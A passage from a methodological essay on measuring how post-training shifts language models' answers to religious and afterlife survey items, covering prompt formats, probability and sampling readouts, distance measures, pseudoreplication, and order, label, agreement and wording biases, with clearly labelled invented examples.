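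Afterlife questions have similar gaps. Pew's question about heaven describes a place "where people who have led good lives are eternally rewarded". Buddhist teaching includes heavens, but nobody stays in them forever. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Lopez-Sola and colleagues used an item that mentions rebirth.

Suppose that post-training moved a model's answers from those of a Baptist in Texas to those of a devout Buddhist in Thailand. Its scores on a personal God and an eternal heaven would fall. A researcher who asked only about those beliefs would conclude that post-training had made the model secular, when questions about karma and rebirth would have shown that it had changed religions. Less extreme shifts of this kind seem quite possible, since a model that stops endorsing a personal God may still endorse a conscious universe.

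The solution is to include items from several traditions and report them separately. Some already exist, such as the YouGov item on karma and a GSS question about the supernatural powers of dead ancestors. Items on rebirth, local gods and spirits, and the existence of more than one god would have to come from elsewhere.

### Questions the models may have read before

These surveys are public, so most models' training text probably includes their wording and news reports of their results. A base model trained on many reports that most Americans believe in heaven may answer yes for much the same reason that it can complete a famous quotation. The answer would still be the model's expressed position under those conditions, but it might not carry over to a question worded differently.

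Lopez-Sola and colleagues paraphrased all 18 PI-18 items and got nearly the same scores. This is reassuring, but they tested the eight released models, not either version of Llama 3.1 70B. I would worry more about the base version, because it has been trained only to continue documents like those in its training data. If memorised text raises the base model's scores and has less effect after post-training, some of the apparent shift would come from the model relying less on memory.

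### Four ways to put a question to a model

Developers post-train models on conversations in a chat template, in which special markers open and close each turn. When a researcher types a question into the usual interface, the software adds these markers automatically and may also add other text, such as the date or a default system prompt. The researcher should check for any extra text.

A base model has no chat template, so the researcher has to write the beginning of a document in which the answer would naturally come next. There are at least three reasonable ways to do this.

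One option is to format the item as a plain transcript. The researcher writes "User:" followed by the item, then "Assistant:" on a new line, and the model continues from there. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used this format for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B. It looks as much like a chat as ordinary text can, so the two models answer under fairly similar conditions. But the internet is now full of chatbot conversations, and the word "Assistant" can prompt the base model to imitate them. Its answers would then resemble those of a post-trained model, and the comparison would understate the effect of post-training.

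The researcher can format the prompt as a questionnaire that lists the item and its options and ends with "Response:". The imagined writer is then an anonymous person filling in a form, not a chatbot. This format is probably the closest to how people answered when they supplied the human norms.

In an *interview* format, an interviewer introduces the survey and reads out the item, and the model writes the respondent's reply. People in interviews tend to explain themselves, so this format may produce longer and more personal answers. The introduction can also easily include details that influence the answer. If it mentions Alabama, the model will probably produce a more religious respondent than if it mentions Stockholm. Even when the researcher leaves out such details, the model still has to answer as some particular kind of person.

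None of the three formats is neutral, because the format largely determines whose answers a base model imitates. A post-trained model can still continue ordinary text, so researchers can give it the same three documents as the base model and also test it with the chat template.

Some instruments need more adaptation before a base model can answer them. The worldview survey's system prompt requires a JSON reply with a list of selected options and a short explanation. Kim and colleagues' prompts for the IDAQ require step-by-step reasoning between one pair of tags and a rating between another. Both sets of instructions were written for post-trained models, which have been trained extensively to follow instructions. A base model might ignore them or write the next survey question instead. The PI-18 is easier to adapt because a good answer is one of six phrases, such as "slightly agree".

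### Separating the weights from the format

The simplest comparison gives the base model a transcript and the post-trained model its chat template, so both the weights and the format differ. A crossed design separates their effects by giving at least one of the models both formats.

Suppose a researcher measures agreement with statements about God and an afterlife on a scale from 0 to 5 and gets these scores, which are invented:

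| | Plain transcript | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | not asked |
| Post-trained model | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The simple comparison is between 2.6 and 1.7, a drop of 0.9. The post-trained model's score in the transcript lets us divide this drop into two steps:

$$\underbrace{1.7 - 2.6}_{-0.9} = \underbrace{(2.3 - 2.6)}_{-0.3} + \underbrace{(1.7 - 2.3)}_{-0.6}$$

Only the weights change in the first step, and only the format changes in the second, so the change in weights accounts for 0.3 of the drop and the change in format for 0.6. Without the middle score, the researcher would have attributed the full 0.9 to the weights.

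The 0.6 is partly an effect of post-training too, since the markers in the template affect the model mainly because post-training taught it to answer as an assistant when they appear. If developers taught a model to be an assistant only in that setting, nearly all of the effect would be counted as "format". The 0.6 does show that the change depends on the setting. Most users get the chat template, so the 1.7 is the better guide to what they will read, while the 0.3 is more useful for judging whether post-training changed the model's answers more generally.

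The division also depends on which step comes first. Suppose the researcher fills the empty cell by giving the base model the template's markers, and it scores 2.4. With the template held fixed, the effect of the weights is 1.7 − 2.4 = −0.7, more than twice the −0.3 found with the transcript. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, meaning that the effect of the weights depends on the format. The score of 2.4 is hard to trust, because a base model may have had little or no training on those markers and may treat them as noise. I would report it, but rely more on formats that both models can handle.

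Using several plain formats helps with this. Here is a larger invented example for the same pair:

| | Transcript | "Response:" | Interview | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.1 | not asked |
| Post-trained model | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Difference | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | |

The base model's score moves by half a point depending on the format, which is more than the two models differ in any one column. But the post-trained model scores between 0.2 and 0.4 lower in every column, so the researcher can be fairly confident that the post-trained weights lower the score a little. Comparing the base model in the interview with the post-trained model in its template would have shown a drop of 1.4. If the sign of the difference had varied from column to column, the researcher should have concluded that the shift depends on how the question is asked.

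The rest of the procedure also has to stay the same: the items, the options and their order, the sampling settings, and the scoring method. Lopez-Sola and colleagues used the same sampling settings for both versions of Llama, but ran the survey 20 times on the base model and 10 times on the post-trained one because the base model's answers varied more. The unequal number of runs is fine when comparing averages.

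Their design, however, leaves out the middle score, the post-trained model's score with the transcript. They explain that the base model got a transcript because it has no chat template, which implies that the post-trained model got its chat template. If so, their results show the sum of the two steps but not the size of each. Filling the gap would take only 180 short replies, from ten runs of the PI-18 on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the same transcript that the base model received.

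Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by altering a post-trained model internally and giving it the same prompts before and after. But this measures the effect of their alteration, not the effect of post-training.

### How people's answers change with the way of asking

Pollsters have a similar problem when they change how they survey people. Pew carried out its Religious Landscape Study by telephone in 2007 and 2014, with interviewers reading out the questions. In 2023–24, 97% of respondents answered online or on paper. If fewer Americans now said that religion was very important to them, this could have been because the country had changed or because people answered differently without an interviewer.

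To find out, Pew ran a "bridge study". Interviewers telephoned a separate sample of 1,519 adults during the same period and asked them many of the questions that the 36,908 people in the main survey answered. The differences below are from Pew Research Center's *2023-24 Religious Landscape Study (RLS-III) Final Bridge Study Topline* (2025).

| Answer | Telephone minus main survey (percentage points) |
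|---|---|
| Religion is very important in my life | +6 |
| I read scripture at least once a week | +7 |
| I feel deep spiritual peace at least once a week | +11 |
| I pray or read scripture with my children (parents only) | +22 |
| I believe in God or a universal spirit | +2 |
| I do not believe in God or a universal spirit | −4 |
| There is a heaven | −2 |
| There is no heaven | −5 |
| No answer on heaven | +7 |

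There seem to be two reasons for this. People talking to an interviewer sometimes give the answer that makes them look better, and in the United States it apparently looks good to pray with one's children. Telephone respondents can also say they don't know, an option the online and paper versions don't offer. Pew Research Center's *Appendix A* explains that this can reduce the number who choose one of the listed answers, and it would account for most of the pattern on heaven.

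Reported belief varies much less with survey mode than reported devotion does. Pew Research Center's *How many people would say that they believed in God* (2010) had earlier found that 92% of Americans said they believed in God in a 2007 telephone survey, and 93% in a 2008 online survey by other pollsters. Pew therefore treats its figures for belief in God, heaven and hell as comparable over time, with some caution, but its figures for attendance at services as not comparable. Pew Research Center (2021) had already found that people report attending less often when they fill in the survey themselves.

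There is no good reason to expect the same pattern in language models, since a chat template does not cause embarrassment. The nearest equivalent is probably a habit, learned in post-training, of giving answers that human raters liked, and that habit could affect answers about God as much as answers about prayer. Pew's method still applies. Pew collected extra data and judged, question by question, how much of the difference in answers the change of mode explained. The post-trained model's score in the plain transcript serves the same purpose as Pew's bridge study.

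Researchers who study models have an advantage over Pew here. Pew could not interview the same people twice in the same state of mind, so it compared two samples, which also differed in other ways. The telephone respondents were 11 points less likely to be married, for example, so some of the differences in the table may come from differences between the people sampled. The 2-point difference on God could also be chance, since the margin of error for the telephone sample was 3.3 points. With a model, a researcher can put the same question to the same weights in both formats, as many times as necessary, and the model will not remember earlier attempts.

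Survey mode also affects the human norms that researchers compare models with. Schapiro (2026) reports in *Recent Changes in GSS Questions on Religion* that the GSS has moved over its last three rounds from mostly face-to-face interviews to a mix of modes built around a web questionnaire. Kim and colleagues use GSS answers on religion from 2011 onwards, so their human averages could come from before the change, after it or both. The IDAQ comparison is also mismatched, because the models had to reason step by step before giving a rating, while the people simply chose a number.

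The "don't know" option needs the same care. Kim and colleagues tell the model in their GSS prompt that it may decline by selecting the neutral option, but the question about life after death offers only yes and no. The model therefore has no option for declining, whereas a person surveyed by Pew over the telephone can say "I don't know".

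## Turning replies into scores and a measured shift

Researchers usually score a model's answers for a given item and format in one of three ways. They look up the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, have it pick an option many times and count the picks, or let it write freely and classify the text. These methods can give different results for the same model and item, so a comparison of a base model with its post-trained version needs to use the same method for both.

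### Looking up the probabilities

Take the GSS question about life after death, with "1" for yes and "2" for no. The researcher looks up the probabilities of these two tokens at the point where the answer should come. They seldom add up to 1, because the model also gives some probability to tokens that aren't options. With $m_k$ for the probability of option $k$, the researcher therefore divides by the total:

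$$M = \sum_j m_j, \qquad p_k = \frac{m_k}{M}$$

If option $k$ is worth $s_k$ points and the model chooses it with probability $p_k$, the model's expected score on the item is $\sum_k s_k\,p_k$. Kim and colleagues read GSS answers from the token probabilities, which avoids sampling noise.

The division hides the size of $M$. In an invented example, a base model gives yes 0.21 and no 0.14, so $M$ is 0.35, while its post-trained version gives yes 0.59 and no 0.40, so $M$ is 0.99. After the division, both models have a yes score of about 60%, and the measured shift is almost zero. But the base model put 65% of its probability on something else, such as a line break, a quotation mark or the word "Well". Some of those continuations would have led to a yes or a no a few words later. If all of them led to yes, the base model's share of yes would be 0.86, and if none did, it would be 0.21. For the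 post-trained model, the same limits are 0.60 and 0.59. The base model's 60% is therefore close to worthless, but readers can't see this unless the researcher reports $M$ for each model and item.

A gap in this direction is common. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024), nearly all post-trained models put significantly more probability on the valid answers than their base versions did. But post-trained models can also put little probability on valid answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) asked 18 families of open models for a random whole number and computed the probability of every possible answer. Ansari excluded any case where the valid answers totaled less than 0.10 from the main comparisons, because the rest of the calculation would then describe a small minority of what the model does. For numbers from 1 to 30, the total ranged from 0.21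 to almost 1 among the post-trained models that Ansari kept, and was far below 0.21 for a few others.

The same study is a good guide to some technical problems. A number with a space in front of it is usually a different token from the same number without one, so the researcher has to add the two probabilities. Longer numbers are harder because the model may have to write them as several tokens. On the IDAQ's scale from 0 to 10, for example, it may have to write "10" as "1" followed by "0". If it gives the token "1" a probability of 0.40 and continues with "0" three times out of four, the answer 10 has a probability of 0.30 and the answer 1 only 0.10. A researcher who looked only at the first token would record a very high rating as a very low one. Ansari avoids this by multiplying each answer's probability by the probability that the model stops there.

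The answer also has to come at the same place for both models. A base model's prompt ends with something like "A:", so an answer is the natural next token. A post-trained model in its chat template may open with "Sure" instead, so Ansari began its reply with "Answer: " and had the model continue from there. Models that reason in writing before they answer need another step. For one small Qwen model, the marker that opens the reasoning had a probability of 0.9997, and all the valid numbers together had a probability of about $6 \times 10^{-15}$. Ansari closed the reasoning section in advance, and warns that the results may not hold for the model's normal mode.

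Commercial models give researchers fewer token probabilities to work with. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) notes that the cloud-based models it tested return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. That is usually enough for a question with two options, but if an option falls outside the top 20, its probability is unknown, and researchers shouldn't record it as zero.

### Counting sampled choices

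The second readout needs only the model's written replies. In the PI-18 runs of Lopez-Sola and colleagues, a program matched each reply to one of the six answer phrases. It looked for "disagree" before "agree" because "disagree" contains "agree", so the opposite order would have counted every disagreement as agreement. For a similar reason, it looked for two-word phrases such as "slightly agree" before single words.

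Phrase matching works when the model sticks to the set phrases, but it would count "I can't say that I strongly agree" as strong agreement. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tried simple matching on looser replies to opinion questions and got the right option for only 55% of them. A small language model they trained on about a thousand hand-labelled replies got 99%. Base models are more likely to reply in unexpected ways, so someone should read a sample of the raw replies from both models before trusting the scores.

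Reverse-worded items, for which agreement means a low score, can also mislead. Suppose a base model more or less ignores negation and answers 4, on an agreement scale from 0 to 5, to both "There is a God" and "There is no God". Reverse scoring turns the second answer into a 1, so the average is 2.5. If the post-trained version still answers 4 to the first statement but handles the negation correctly and answers 1 to the second, its average is 4. The scale then shows a rise of 1.5 points in belief in God, although only the model's handling of negation has changed. This could happen in practice. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions and found that several of the base models judged the truth of negated statements poorly, and that post-training repaired this. Ordinary and reverse-worded items are therefore worth scoring separately.

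How varied the sampled choices are depends on the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. If the answer is a single token, a temperature of $T$ changes the probability of option $k$ to

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the program samples replies according to the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the most likely option, and close to 0 the program picks it every time. Lopez-Sola and colleagues ran the PI-18 at 0.7 where that setting was available, so the scores from those runs vary somewhat less than they would at 1.

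With enough sampled replies, counting answers should give the same result as computing their probabilities at the same temperature. Ansari checked this with 5,000 replies from one model at a temperature of 0.7. The most common number came up in 58.7% of the valid replies, and its computed probability was 57.9%. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether texts were offensive and also found little difference between the two methods. Both methods came much closer to the spread of human judgements than asking the model to state the percentages itself.

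Pavlovic and Poesio left invalid replies out of the denominator, as most researchers do. This has the same effect as dividing by $M$, so researchers should report how many replies were valid. That number can easily go unrecorded when retries are automatic. In the worldview survey, Lopez-Sola and colleagues' program discarded any reply it couldn't read and asked again, up to eight times. A model that gives a valid reply once in five attempts can then end up with a complete set of answers, just like one that gives a valid reply every time.

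### Classifying free text

When people ask a chatbot about death, they don't usually tell it to reply with a 1 or a 2. A researcher can get closer to normal use by letting the model write a few sentences and then classifying the position they express. Classifying replies by hand is slow, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge, do it.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, used this readout to follow models through post-training. They selected 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, turning statements into questions where necessary. They then did the following with each one:

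1. The model wrote five replies of up to 256 tokens, at a temperature of 0.7. For base models, the prompt ended with "Response:".
2. GPT-4o read each reply and gave a probability that it supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.
3. They averaged these probabilities over the five replies, and then over the 50 questions on the topic.

The shift for a topic is the difference between two such averages, for instance a rise in "support" from 0.30 to 0.45. The method would be easy to apply to the claim that there is life after death.

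Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92. That is decent, but a sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, and raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy. If 85% of replies are neutral, a judge that assigns labels at random in roughly the right proportions will agree with people more than 70% of the time. In that case, Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for chance agreement, would be about 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement.

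For a matched pair, agreement also has to be similar for both models. A base model's replies may drift off topic or contradict themselves halfway through, and if the judge tends to label such text neutral, post-training will appear to have made the model's views firmer. Separate checks on 100 replies from each model would detect this. Averaging also loses some information, because five replies that the judge rates as 60% likely to be supportive give the same result as three clearly supportive replies and two clearly neutral ones. A researcher interested in religious positions would probably want to know whether a model gives vague replies or takes different positions from one reply to the next.

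### When the readouts disagree

In 2024, Wang and colleagues showed that the choice of readout can matter a great deal. They gave six post-trained models 414 opinion questions from Pew surveys and, for each question, compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The two differed on 66% of the questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and on 13% for the largest. Refusals explained only part of this. When the prompt included a sample answer, "Answer: C", the first-token readout for the largest model gave C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

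In *Look at the Text*, an overlapping team (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used knowledge questions to test which readout was steadier. The first-token and written answers disagreed between 10% and 57% of the time. In the models with frequent mismatches, typos and reordered options changed the written answers less than the first-token ones. The worst case was Google's Gemma 7B, which usually began its reply by repeating the word "Answer:", so its first token wasn't an option. It got 30% of the questions right by first token and 51% by written answer. Reading its third token instead helped only a little.

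These models are old, and newer ones follow instructions better. *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) compared the ratings that models wrote with the average rating implied by their probabilities. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.99, depending on the model and the question. Qwen3-8B wrote its most probable answer for at least 95% of items, but for OLMo the figure fell as low as 58%, even though nearly all of its probability was on valid answers. So a high $M$ doesn't guarantee that the readouts agree. Some of the mismatch arose because a rating out of 100 can take several tokens to write.

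The direction of an effect can also depend on the measure. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) measured in two ways how edits to a model's stated reasons affected its choices. The two measures agreed on the direction in all six comparisons of the edits' content, but disagreed in four of the six comparisons of their position.

It seems best to use both token probabilities and written answers on each model in a matched pair. Token probabilities suit a base model completing a questionnaire, and written answers are what users of the post-trained model see. If both readouts show a fall in belief in an afterlife, the researcher can be fairly confident about the direction of the shift. The two main studies of religious and metaphysical answers used different readouts for their central surveys, the PI-18 and the GSS, so the sizes of their effects aren't directly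 comparable.

### Five measures of the same shift

Suppose the readout has produced a full distribution for each model. The item is "God exists", with four options scored from 0 ("definitely not") to 3 ("definitely"). All the numbers are invented. The last column is a random-answer control, the result a respondent would get by choosing options at random.

| | People | Base | Post-trained | Random |
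|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely not (0) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Probably not (1) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Probably (2) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Definitely (3) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | 2.30 | 1.65 | 1.98 | 1.50 |
| **Standard deviation** | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.40 | 1.12 |
| **Total variation distance from people** | | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| **Wasserstein distance from people** | | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
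| **Kullback–Leibler divergence from people** | | 0.21 | 1.47 | 0.30 |

By all three distances, post-training moves the model's answers further from people's, even though the mean rises from 1.65 to 1.98, about half of the way to the human mean of 2.30. The distances grow because post-training concentrates the answers on "probably", which the model gives nine times out of ten, while most people answer "definitely" and a fifth of people don't believe in God.

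*Total variation distance* is the share of the probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

For people and the post-trained model, this is half of 0.08 + 0.07 + 0.70 + 0.55, or 0.70. The measure does not account for the order of the options, so moving an answer from "definitely" to "probably" counts as much as moving it to "definitely not". That is a drawback here, but it makes the measure suitable for questions with unordered options, such as the worldview survey's question about deity.

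*Wasserstein distance* also counts how far the probability has to move. With $P_k$ and $Q_k$ for the share of answers at option $k$ or below, and options one point apart,

$$W(p,q) = \sum_k |P_k - Q_k|$$

The cumulative shares below the top option are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 for people and 0.02, 0.05 and 0.95 for the post-trained model. The gaps are 0.08, 0.15 and 0.55, which add up to 0.78. Most of that sum comes from answers that moved a single step, from "definitely" to "probably", which is why the post-trained model does less badly on this measure than on total variation. The formula treats all steps as equal, although the step from "probably not" to "probably" arguably matters more than the others.

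*Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how badly the model's probabilities predict people's answers:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

$p$ is the human distribution and $q$ is the model's. The measure is large when the model assigns little probability to an answer that many people give. The post-trained model assigns "definitely" a probability of 0.05, while 0.60 of people choose it, and that option alone contributes 1.49. The total is slightly lower, at 1.47, because "probably" contributes a negative amount. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 1.16, so a report has to state the direction.

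If the model never picks an option that some people choose, the divergence from people to the model is infinite. Kim and colleagues, who measure in this direction, prevent this by smoothing, which in their case means adding 0.5 to every option. The effect depends on whether the 0.5 is added to counts or to probabilities. On a question with four options, adding it to counts from 100 replies gives an option the model never picked a share of about 0.005, while adding it to probabilities that sum to 1 gives that option about 0.17, which makes every model look much more varied than it is.

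As the random-answer column shows, the post-trained model is further from people than random answers are by total variation and Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the base model is only slightly closer than random answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) found something similar in real data in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. After they corrected for the order of the options, models' answers to US census questions were far closer to random answers than to those of any human population they tried. A base model that scores close to people may be answering almost at random on an item where people are divided.

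To measure the shift from post-training itself, the researcher has to compare the two models directly instead of using any of these distances. The models' means differ by 0.33, but the total variation distance between them is 0.65 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.83. The difference in means misses most of the change because answers moved towards "probably" from both ends of the scale, so the movements partly cancelled out. A summary in words can also mislead, because it depends on the statistic behind it. People affirm God's existence in 80% of answers, the base model in 55% and the post-trained model in 95%. By that count, post-training made the model more of a believer than people are, but by the mean it is still less of one.

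Temperature can reverse the direction of the shift. At a temperature of 0, the base model always answers "definitely" and the post-trained model always answers "probably", so the mean falls from 3 to 2 instead of rising by 0.33. For a single item, it is therefore safest to publish the distributions, which take up no more space than the measures.

Distances also come out too large when the researcher estimates them from a few replies. Ten replies drawn from the base model's distribution will be, on average, a total variation distance of 0.22 from that same distribution. For the post-trained model the figure is about 0.10, because its answers vary less. In a study with ten replies per model, this discrepancy alone could produce small differences between the two models' distances from people. Splitting one model's replies into two halves and measuring the distance between them shows how large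 the problem is.

### A hundred repeats and three models

Repeated replies from a language model give a better estimate of how that model answers one question in one format. They contain no information about other models or other questions about God, just as asking one person the same question a hundred times does not survey a hundred people. In the worked item, a hundred replies from the base model would estimate its mean with a standard error of 0.11, and ten thousand would reduce that to 0.01. At a temperature of 0, repeating the question doesn't improve even this estimate, because the replies are practically identical.

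Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is a single reply, from the unit of analysis, which is whatever the conclusion is about. If the conclusion is about models, the researcher should average each model's replies and treat the average as one data point, or use a statistical model that accounts for the grouping. Counting every reply separately, known as pseudoreplication, makes the error bars far too narrow, and the low variety of post-trained models' answers narrows them further. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a "significant" change in moral ratings when all the answers lie within 0.3 points of each other on a seven-point scale.

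Kim and colleagues' result on belief in God shows what this means in practice. They put one question to three models, 100 times each, before and after suppressing the activity associated with refusals. That makes 300 replies in each condition, but only three combinations of model and question. The average scores were:

| Model | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 4.13 | 4.66 | +0.53 |
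| Gemma 2 9B | 4.55 | 4.82 | +0.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

The sample size for a claim about models in general is three, and arguably less, since two of the three are related models from Google. Only one question is available to support a broader claim about belief in God. A paired t-test on the three changes gives a p-value of about 0.22, but Kim and colleagues report one below 0.001. They say they grouped their errors by model and question, which is the right approach, but it is hard to see how three changes of this size could produce such a small p-value unless the repeats counted as separate evidence. The effect may well be real, and their survey as a whole has many more questions. Still, the results on this question are best read as a description of three models, which is also what Lin recommends when there are very few models.

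Lopez-Sola and colleagues treat each of their eight released models as one unit of analysis, but note that these models aren't independent because they share training text and similar methods. Because they have only one Llama pair, they compare its two models with a permutation test, which pools the 20 base and 10 post-trained runs, randomly reassigns them to the two groups many times, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. A significant result means only that these two models differ by more than their run-to-run variation.

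Researchers need repeated runs to know how much a model's answers vary before they call any difference a shift. On the worldview survey, two runs of the same model gave different answers to 13% of the questions on average, compared with 22% for runs of two different models. The same-model figure ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a change on a fifth of the questions would be unusual for Claude Opus 5 but normal for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

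Beyond that point, adding questions or matched pairs of models is more useful than repeating the same question. With 300 replies per condition, a researcher could ask three models one question a hundred times each, or twenty-five questions about God, the afterlife and the supernatural four times each. The second design gives a rougher estimate for each question, but it can show whether a shift extends beyond a single wording. Testing whether the shift extends beyond a few models requires more matched pairs.

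## Order, labels and wording: checking that the prompt did not produce the answer

Asking twenty-five questions instead of one doesn't help much if the same feature of the prompt biases every answer in the same direction. For example, if every item in the YouGov battery ends with the option "definitely does exist", a model that tends to pick the last option will appear to believe in ghosts, karma and werewolves. If post-training then weakened that tendency, the model would appear to have lost all these beliefs.

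### Position and label bias

The ghost example is a case of position bias, a pull towards an option because of its place in the list. Label bias is a pull towards a particular letter or number, such as "A", wherever it stands. Most prompts put "A" first, so a researcher has to vary the order and the letters separately to tell the two apart. Here are invented probabilities that a model answers yes to "Do you believe there is life after death?":

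| | "Yes" comes first | "Yes" comes second |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" has the letter A | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| "Yes" has the letter B | 0.49 | 0.45 |

A researcher who used only the usual format, with "yes" first and labelled A, would report that the model affirms an afterlife 65% of the time, but the average over all four versions is 55%. Labelling "yes" B lowers the rate by 16 points, while listing "yes" second lowers it by only 4. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites evidence that label bias is usually larger than order bias in real models as well.

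For *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the pull of "A" in 43 models. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks people about their sex, income, health insurance and so on. They rearranged the answers in every possible order, up to a limit for long lists, and counted how often each model chose "A". On a question with $k$ options, an unbiased model would choose "A" $1/k$ of the time, because every answer takes its turn in that slot. The rest is bias:

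$$\text{A-bias} = P(\text{A}) - \frac{1}{k}$$

All 43 models had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled "A", even when that answer was no longer first in the list. The bias was about as strong in post-trained models as in base models.

Averaging over all the orders cancels this bias, and this correction left the models' answers close to random. The base models spread their answers almost evenly over the options whatever the question, while the post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question. But even GPT-4, whose answers were closest to people's, was closer to the census than to an even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

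This changes how we should read a 2023 result from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, who found that base models' opinions were closest to those of several groups, including Protestants and Roman Catholics. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, of the religious groups in that survey, these two gave the most evenly spread answers, so a program that chose answers at random would also have appeared closest to them.

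Census questions are an extreme case because a model has no sex or income to report, so near-random answers to them don't imply near-random answers about vampires. The models are also old, and the newest is from 2024.

Later studies still find order effects, but their size and direction vary considerably. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) put 62 World Values Survey questions to nine post-trained models, and all nine favoured the last option. When the researchers moved an answer from first place to last, Llama 3.1 8B chose it more than 20 times as often. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the options changed average answers by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

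Some recent models are much less sensitive to answer order. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), putting an answer first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points on average. The exception was gpt-5-mini, which favoured the last option by 23 points on yes-or-no questions but the first option by 16 points when it could restate its view freely.

A bias matters for a matched pair if it differs between the two models, and it often does. In *RBCorr*, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) tested six matched pairs from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families on questions with known answers. On yes-or-no questions, all the models leaned towards "no", and the post-trained ones usually leaned less. On one set, where half the correct answers were yes, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" about 80% of the time and the post-trained version about 62%. If the two versions leaned by the same amounts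 on "Do you believe in Hell?", post-training could appear to raise belief in hell by nearly 20 points.

### Agreement bias

People tend to agree with statements whatever the statements are about, which survey researchers call acquiescence or agreement bias. A model with this habit would agree that there is a God and also that there isn't one. Researchers can detect it by asking the same question in two opposite ways. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model affirms an afterlife when affirming it means saying yes ("Do you agree that there is life after death?"). Let $p_-$ be the same probability when affirming it means saying no ("Do you disagree that there is life after death?"). Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, combines the two like this:

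$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1, \qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

Here $z$ is the model's position, from −1 to +1, and $b$ is its bias towards the word "yes". If a model affirms the afterlife with probability 0.70 in the first form and 0.40 in the second, then $z$ is 0.10 and $b$ is 0.30. The first question alone would have suggested a fairly firm belief, although the model's position is close to neutral.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested several phrasings on five post-trained models, using legal texts. It concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. I don't think the published counts support this. For the "do you disagree" questions, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of claims the model rejected in a neutral version. But answering "no" to "do you disagree" means accepting the claim, so the right comparison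 is with the number of claims the model accepted. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 2,915 of 3,394 claims in the neutral version but said "no" to "do you disagree" only 1,390 times.

Applying Huang's formula to Braun's "agree" and "disagree" counts gives a bias towards *yes* of 0.20 to 0.30 for four of the models and almost none for GPT-4o. Two of the four might have treated "disagree" as "agree", but that wouldn't explain the other two.

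Huang's own tests used moral dilemmas and ten leading models in 23 configurations. Every configuration had at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero. With a dozen estimates for each, chance would produce that fairly often, but it would not produce the largest effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, had a pull of −0.91, of which −0.70 was towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the option printed last. A balanced pair of yes-or-no questions can completely miss a bias towards approval. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on such questions, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral letters, it favoured the approving verdict by 0.42, whichever letter stood for it.

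The biases were largest on dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided. If the same holds for beliefs, prompt format should matter more for questions about an afterlife than about werewolves. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, since *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some current models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no.

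### Wording effects

"There is life after death, right?" and "There is life after death, maybe?" differ only in their last word. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested both endings on 106 models, using everyday decisions such as what to name a cat. Models agreed about 27 percentage points more often with "maybe?" than with "right?". Part of this difference is reasonable, because a model may take "maybe?" to ask only whether something is possible.

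Parikh also followed four open models through post-training. The ending made no clear difference in the base models, but in the post-trained models agreement was 10 to 28 points higher with "maybe?". Post-training can therefore create a wording effect that the base model didn't have. If something similar happens with religious statements, the measured shift will depend heavily on the researcher's choice of ending.

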